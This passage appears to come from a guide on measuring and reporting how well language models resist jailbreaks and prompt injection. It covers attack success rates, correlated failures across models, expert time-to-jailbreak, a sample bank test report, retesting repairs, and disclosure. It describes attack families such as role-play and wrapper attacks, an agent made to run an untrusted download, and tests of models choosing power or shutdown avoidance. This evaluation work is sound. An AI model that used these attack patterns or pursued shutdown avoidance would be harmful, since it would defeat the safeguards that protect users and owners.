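Standing instructions from the company that deploys a model can also affect its behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 such instructions, casting a model in roles such as sales or medical assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about actions like gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They could often use a small sample of instructions to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. But a company writes one set of instructions, and a test under a different set does not show whether the company's own set makes a bad choice likely.

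Resistance also depends on the agent's tools and surroundings. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it controlled a computer through the screen and in 8.9% when it called tools through text. The overall figure would mislead an owner who never lets the agent control a screen. New tools also create new goals for attackers. When CAISI gave its agent a command line, the red teamers could often make it download and run an untrusted program, an attack AgentDojo had not tested before.

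A model's score can also depend on its settings. Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning ("thinking") wherever they could, to treat all models alike, although many customers leave it on. On the stored attacks, Kimi K2 failed 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it. This result is for one model, so it doesn't show that thinking generally helps.

A newer version of a model can resist attacks much better or worse than the version tested. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the stored attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement may be due to participants having written attacks specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition. An owner who upgrades should test again, even if the supplier describes the change as minor.

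### Two models that fail together

Some owners keep a second model in reserve. Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 attacks to both models, and each fails on 100, a rate of 10%. These two rates don't reveal how many attacks work on both:

| Attacks that break both models | 0 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if both models must fail | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Harm if either failure is enough | 20% | 19% | 10% |
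| Share of the main model's failures that the backup repeats | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The middle column shows what would happen if the models failed independently. The first row applies if the owner has the second model check the first one's actions. The second row applies if an attacker can choose which model to use. If the backup takes over only because the main model's host is offline, the rate is 10%. But if the owner switches because attackers have found a way into the main model, the third row shows whether switching helps.

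The competition suggests that it can be a serious mistake to assume models fail independently. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore be a good backup for Qwen3 VL, but not the other way around. The sample is small, and the overlap may be exaggerated because participants could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on another.

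For larger groups of models, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attacks it takes to break a chosen share of the group and divides by the number of models. If one attack breaks three of four models and another breaks the fourth, breaking all four takes two attacks and the score is 2/4 = 0.5. If each model needs its own attack, the score is 1. A low score means the models share weaknesses.

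They used this measure to study distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. After ten small language models had trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the score for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. These percentages describe changes in different quantities, so the larger fall is weak evidence on its own. An experiment with 20 classifiers of handwritten digits gave clearer evidence. After the classifiers had trained on labels from one shared teacher, breaking the group took substantially fewer attacks, but the individual success rates did not noticeably change.

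A better search for shared attacks might break the same group of models with fewer attacks. An owner with two models can avoid most of this problem by sending both the same attacks and counting how many succeed on both. Two models from different companies may still have learned from the same teacher model.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Some testers report how long an expert takes to defeat a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announces UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, states that the time the institute's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system tested remained vulnerable.

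A yes-or-no result would have hidden this improvement, since the red teamers eventually succeeded against every model. Time, like FAR.AI's dollar estimates, has a practical meaning. Seven hours of expert work will deter a bored teenager but probably not a well-funded group. Measuring effort also avoids some weaknesses of a fixed list, because experts adapt as they work.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreak times for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvements to developers' investment in safeguards. On one model, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a single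 time for a whole model can be as misleading as a single success rate.

The time experts take to find a jailbreak is also a noisy measurement. Suppose the chance of finding one is the same in every minute of work, and the experts search each model once. Times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, a 42-fold difference, would then be compatible with a true ratio of average times anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. Five independent searches per model with the same averages would narrow the range to between about 11 and 160. Real searches are probably less random, because experts build on what they learn. But this also means that a team that has already broken one version of a model may break the next one faster, even if it is just as strong.

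The result also depends on who searches and on how many requests a jailbreak must work for to count as universal. A success rate from a fixed list is much easier for another team to reproduce.

Expert hours measure how long it takes to discover an attack, but the next attacker may only have to copy it. If someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, others can use it within minutes, until the developer blocks it. An owner who mainly expects copied attacks can learn more from how often the attacks on an up-to-date list succeed, while one who expects a determined attacker should give more weight to the hours.

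## What a useful report to the model's owner contains

Suppose a bank plans to use model A in an assistant for its customers and has hired a tester. From the tester's report, the bank has to work out what to repair first and how far it can trust the figures. A short version could look like this, with invented details added to model A's results:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model A, version 2.1, set up as customers will use it, with the bank's standing instructions, content filter and account-lookup tool. Test dates: 7–11 September 2026. |
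| Threat model | A customer with an ordinary login who wants harmful help or other people's data, types single messages and can't see the standing instructions. |
| Goals and families | Fraud, privacy and weapons; role-play, encoding, override and wrapper attacks. |
| Attempts | 480, with 40 different goals in each of 12 cells and one attempt per goal. Baseline: 10 harmful responses to 120 plain requests (8%). |
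| Judge | A language model. People rejected 5 of the 57 successes it flagged, which leaves 52. They found no missed success in a random 120 of the 423 responses it passed, so it probably missed at most 3% (about 13). |
| Map | Attached, with a count and interval in every cell. Highest: role-play and fraud, 12 of 40 (30%, interval 18–45%). Not tested: long conversations, combined attacks, instructions hidden in documents. |
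| Attempt budget | Role-play and fraud: 12 of 40 goals reached within 1 attempt, 17 within 3, 23 within 10. |
| Worst confirmed failures | Critical: detailed help with a weapon, 1 of 10 repeats. High: a ready-to-send message in the bank's name asking for passwords, 7 of 10 repeats. |
| Summary score | 0.5 × fraud rate + 0.4 × privacy rate + 0.1 × weapons rate = 14.2% (interval about 11–18%). Lower is better. |

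The first row describes the whole assistant because the model is only one part of what an attacker faces. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send attacks through the production system's interface, with the same tools and permissions, so that the test includes its filters.

OWASP AI Exchange also recommends setting minimum coverage before an agent test begins. The tester lists which layers to examine, how deeply to examine them, and how many attacks to use. The layers are the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure and any messages between agents. The bank's tester lists the gaps in coverage beside the heatmap.

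Each failure has a reproduction rate because a prompt that works once may not work again. The table lists two failures because the most severe one does not repeat most often. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it is rare. For agents, OWASP bases severity on how much the agent can do without approval, whether the effect persists, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it.

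The evidence supports the statement that "in September 2026, single role-play messages got harmful help from version 2.1 on 12 of 40 fraud goals." It does not support the claim that "Model A resists 89% of attacks." That figure is 100% minus the overall success rate of 10.8%, and it applies only to an attacker who uses these four attack families equally often and tries once. With ten attempts per goal, role-play succeeded on more than half of the fraud goals.

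### From a weak cell to a repair

Munshi and colleagues want vulnerability maps to become a standard part of safety testing, partly so that developers can target their repairs. The bank's obvious target is fraud requests disguised as role-play. The worst cell on a map usually looks worse than it is, however, so the tester should confirm it with fresh attempts. If 40 of 160 new requests of this kind succeed, the baseline for judging the repair is 25%, not the 30% on the map. The tester keeps these 160 requests away from the engineers.

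The engineers next look for the cause. Only 2 of 40 plain fraud requests drew a harmful response, so the role-play probably matters. They can read the conversations in which the model failed, then change one thing at a time, such as removing the role-play or switching off the content filter in a test copy. If the success rate is the same without the filter, the filter isn't recognising these attacks.

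Privacy needs a different investigation because 8 of 40 plain requests already failed. An engineer can bypass the model and request another customer's data directly from the account system. If the system returns the data, its access control is faulty, and improving the model would only hide the fault. OWASP AI Exchange recommends such direct tests and points out that a rule that exists only in the model's standing instructions is not enforced against injected instructions.

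The cause of a failure narrows the choice of repair. Restricting a tool works well when the harm depends on that tool. If the assistant can look up only the account of the customer who is logged in, no prompt can make it fetch someone else's. Restricting tools doesn't prevent fraudulent messages, which the model can write without any tool. The bank can quickly add a filter for these messages, but a filter built from known role-play prompts may catch little else. Retraining could change how the model responds to a wider range of wordings, but it takes longer, can alter unrelated behaviour, and may be impossible for a bank that rents the model from another company.

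After the repair, the tester retests the same cell and then its neighbours, which on a table-shaped map are the other cells in its row and column. If the repaired cell was role-play on fraud, its neighbours include role-play on privacy and wrapper attacks on fraud. An attacker who finds role-play blocked will probably try wrappers next.

In Munshi and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B, an engineer who rechecked only the old failures would have missed others. With a filter for improbable text in front of the model, 76.5% of the cells that had failed before still failed, and with a program that paraphrased each prompt, 70.0% did. Their percentages also imply that about 27 cells failed with the filter but not without it. The filter may not have caused these failures, since the second search could have found what the first one missed.

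The last part of the retest covers harmless requests. The bank's customers may ask how to recognise a fake message from the bank, and a cautious filter could block the question. Suppose the assistant refused 4 of 200 such questions before the repair and 22 afterwards. The bank then has to decide whether to accept a rise in refusals from 2% to 11% of these questions in exchange for fewer fraud failures, or to ask for a more precise filter.

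### Testing whether the repair worked

The easiest retest is to resend only the prompts that succeeded, but this overstates any improvement and can show one even if nobody has repaired anything. Suppose that under role-play, 8 of the 40 original fraud goals always succeed, 16 succeed a quarter of the time, and 16 never do. One attempt at each goal then produces about 12 successes, eight from the first group and four from the second. If the tester resends those 12 prompts, the first eight succeed again but only about one of the other four does, so about a quarter of the original successes disappear by chance.

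The engineers have also seen these prompts. They may have trained the model on them or adjusted the filter until it caught them, so the retest partly measures whether the system recognises old examples. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. The bank needs to know how the system handles the wider population of similar prompts. If the success rate falls from 30% to 2.5% on the original prompts but only from 25% to 10% on the 160 that the engineers never saw, the repair is real but much smaller than the original prompts suggested. The original prompts are still worth resending after every update, because this takes little effort and a returning failure is a warning that something has broken.

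To see whether a fall could be due to chance, the tester needs an interval for the difference. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates before and after, with Wilson intervals from $l_1$ to $u_1$ and from $l_2$ to $u_2$. If the two sets of attempts are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the fall $p_1 - p_2$ runs from

$$(p_1-p_2) - \sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2 + (u_2-p_2)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad (p_1-p_2) + \sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2 + (p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

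| Before | After | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 15 points | −2 to 31 points |
| 40 of 160 | 16 of 160 | 15 points | 7 to 23 points |
| 40 of 160 | 24 of 160 | 10 points | 1 to 19 points |

With 40 attempts before and after, a fall from 25% to 10% is compatible with no improvement at all. With 160 it isn't.

Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is a common shortcut, but overlap doesn't prove that there is no difference. In the last row of the table, the separate intervals of 19–32% and 10–21% overlap, yet the interval for the fall excludes zero. Overlap is still a useful reason for caution. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions, where overlapping intervals mean there may be no reason to think the second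 model is better.

Sending the same unseen requests to the old and new versions usually gives a more sensitive test. Suppose the old version fails on 10 of 40 and the new one on 4, all of which are among the original 10. The defence now holds on six requests where it failed before, and it has no new failures. If the repair made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The first row of the table compares the same totals without the pairing, and its result was inconclusive. The bank has to keep a working copy of the old version to run this test.

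The judge must also stay the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare versions. If the tester has improved the judge in the meantime, the new judge should regrade the old responses. Someone should also write new attacks for the repaired assistant, as CAISI's red teamers did for Claude.

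### Duties and advice

No general law requires a heatmap or an attack success rate. For many owners, the closest legal duty is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supplier must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article sets a maximum attack success rate or specifies a robustness metric, so a supplier could comply with a figure that buyers can't compare with other suppliers' figures.

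These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The bank's assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk rules if it only answered customers' questions, but not if it also assessed whether they qualified for a loan.

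The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to the International Network's guide, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test measures what it is meant to measure), external validity (the results carry over to real use) and reproducibility (another team can obtain the same results).

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) includes a section on analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims based on the results. A broader NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organisations design tests around their own goals. Its comment period closed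 on 6 October 2026. Corporate Compliance Insights highlights the framework's warning that a system tuned to do well on one benchmark may not do as well in the real world.

An owner can borrow from these documents but shouldn't cite them as standards for red teaming. NIST wrote its January draft for automated benchmarks, and the International Network's guide explicitly leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of results. OWASP AI Exchange covers attacks directly, but its recommendations are professional advice. A bank can make any of this advice binding on its supplier by writing it into the contract, for example by requiring the counts behind every rate and a list of untested threats.

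### Who should see the map

An attacker who got hold of the bank's heatmap would know to try role-play first and to aim at fraud. The prompts behind it would save the attacker even more work. But if the bank publishes nothing, its customers have to take the result on trust.

In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by harm, the attack prompts, the code and the identities of the specific attacks. They treated every publication decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed, as software companies often ask researchers to do, helps less here because all eight models tested are open-weight and nobody can repair every copy. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the test. JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, places more weight on reproducibility and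 requires researchers to release their attack prompts when they submit results.

Under the MLCommons policy, outside readers can find some problems but can't resolve them. The published error rates show that the MLCommons judge must have behaved differently on the benchmark than on the calibration set, but somebody has to read the responses to find out why. Outsiders also can't tell whether encoding attacks had a low success rate because the models resisted them or because the testers chose weak ones.

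Munshi and colleagues made a similar compromise by releasing their maps and method but not the prompts stored in each cell. Their paper still lists twelve cells in which all five additional models failed, and charts the words that appeared most often in successful prompts. This information is much less useful to an attacker than a working prompt, but it suggests where to start.

Controlled access is a compromise that gives different groups different levels of detail. ISED distinguishes three groups: the public; trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers; and the system's developers or owners. For model A, the public could see the version, threat model, number of attempts, judge's errors and overall rates. The bank and its engineers would get every prompt and response. A trusted auditor would see enough of the log to check the public figures.

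MLCommons keeps its full records for authorised auditors and researchers. One of its member organisations has used this access to review the attack code. Such a review can catch badly implemented attacks, but a member is not fully independent of MLCommons, and reviewing the code does not check the judge's verdicts.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes PySyft, a tool that lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or obtaining a copy. An outsider could use a tool like this to recalculate model A's rates and intervals. A person would still have to read responses to check the verdicts.

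The bank's tester could give an auditor the complete log before publishing any results. The auditor would pick 100 rows at random, including responses that the judge had passed as safe, and grade them without seeing the original verdicts. Resending the prompts from a second set of rows to the same version of the assistant would show whether the failures still occur. The auditor could then publish how often its grades matched the judge's, how often the repeated prompts gave the same result, and the number of rows behind each figure, without releasing any prompts.
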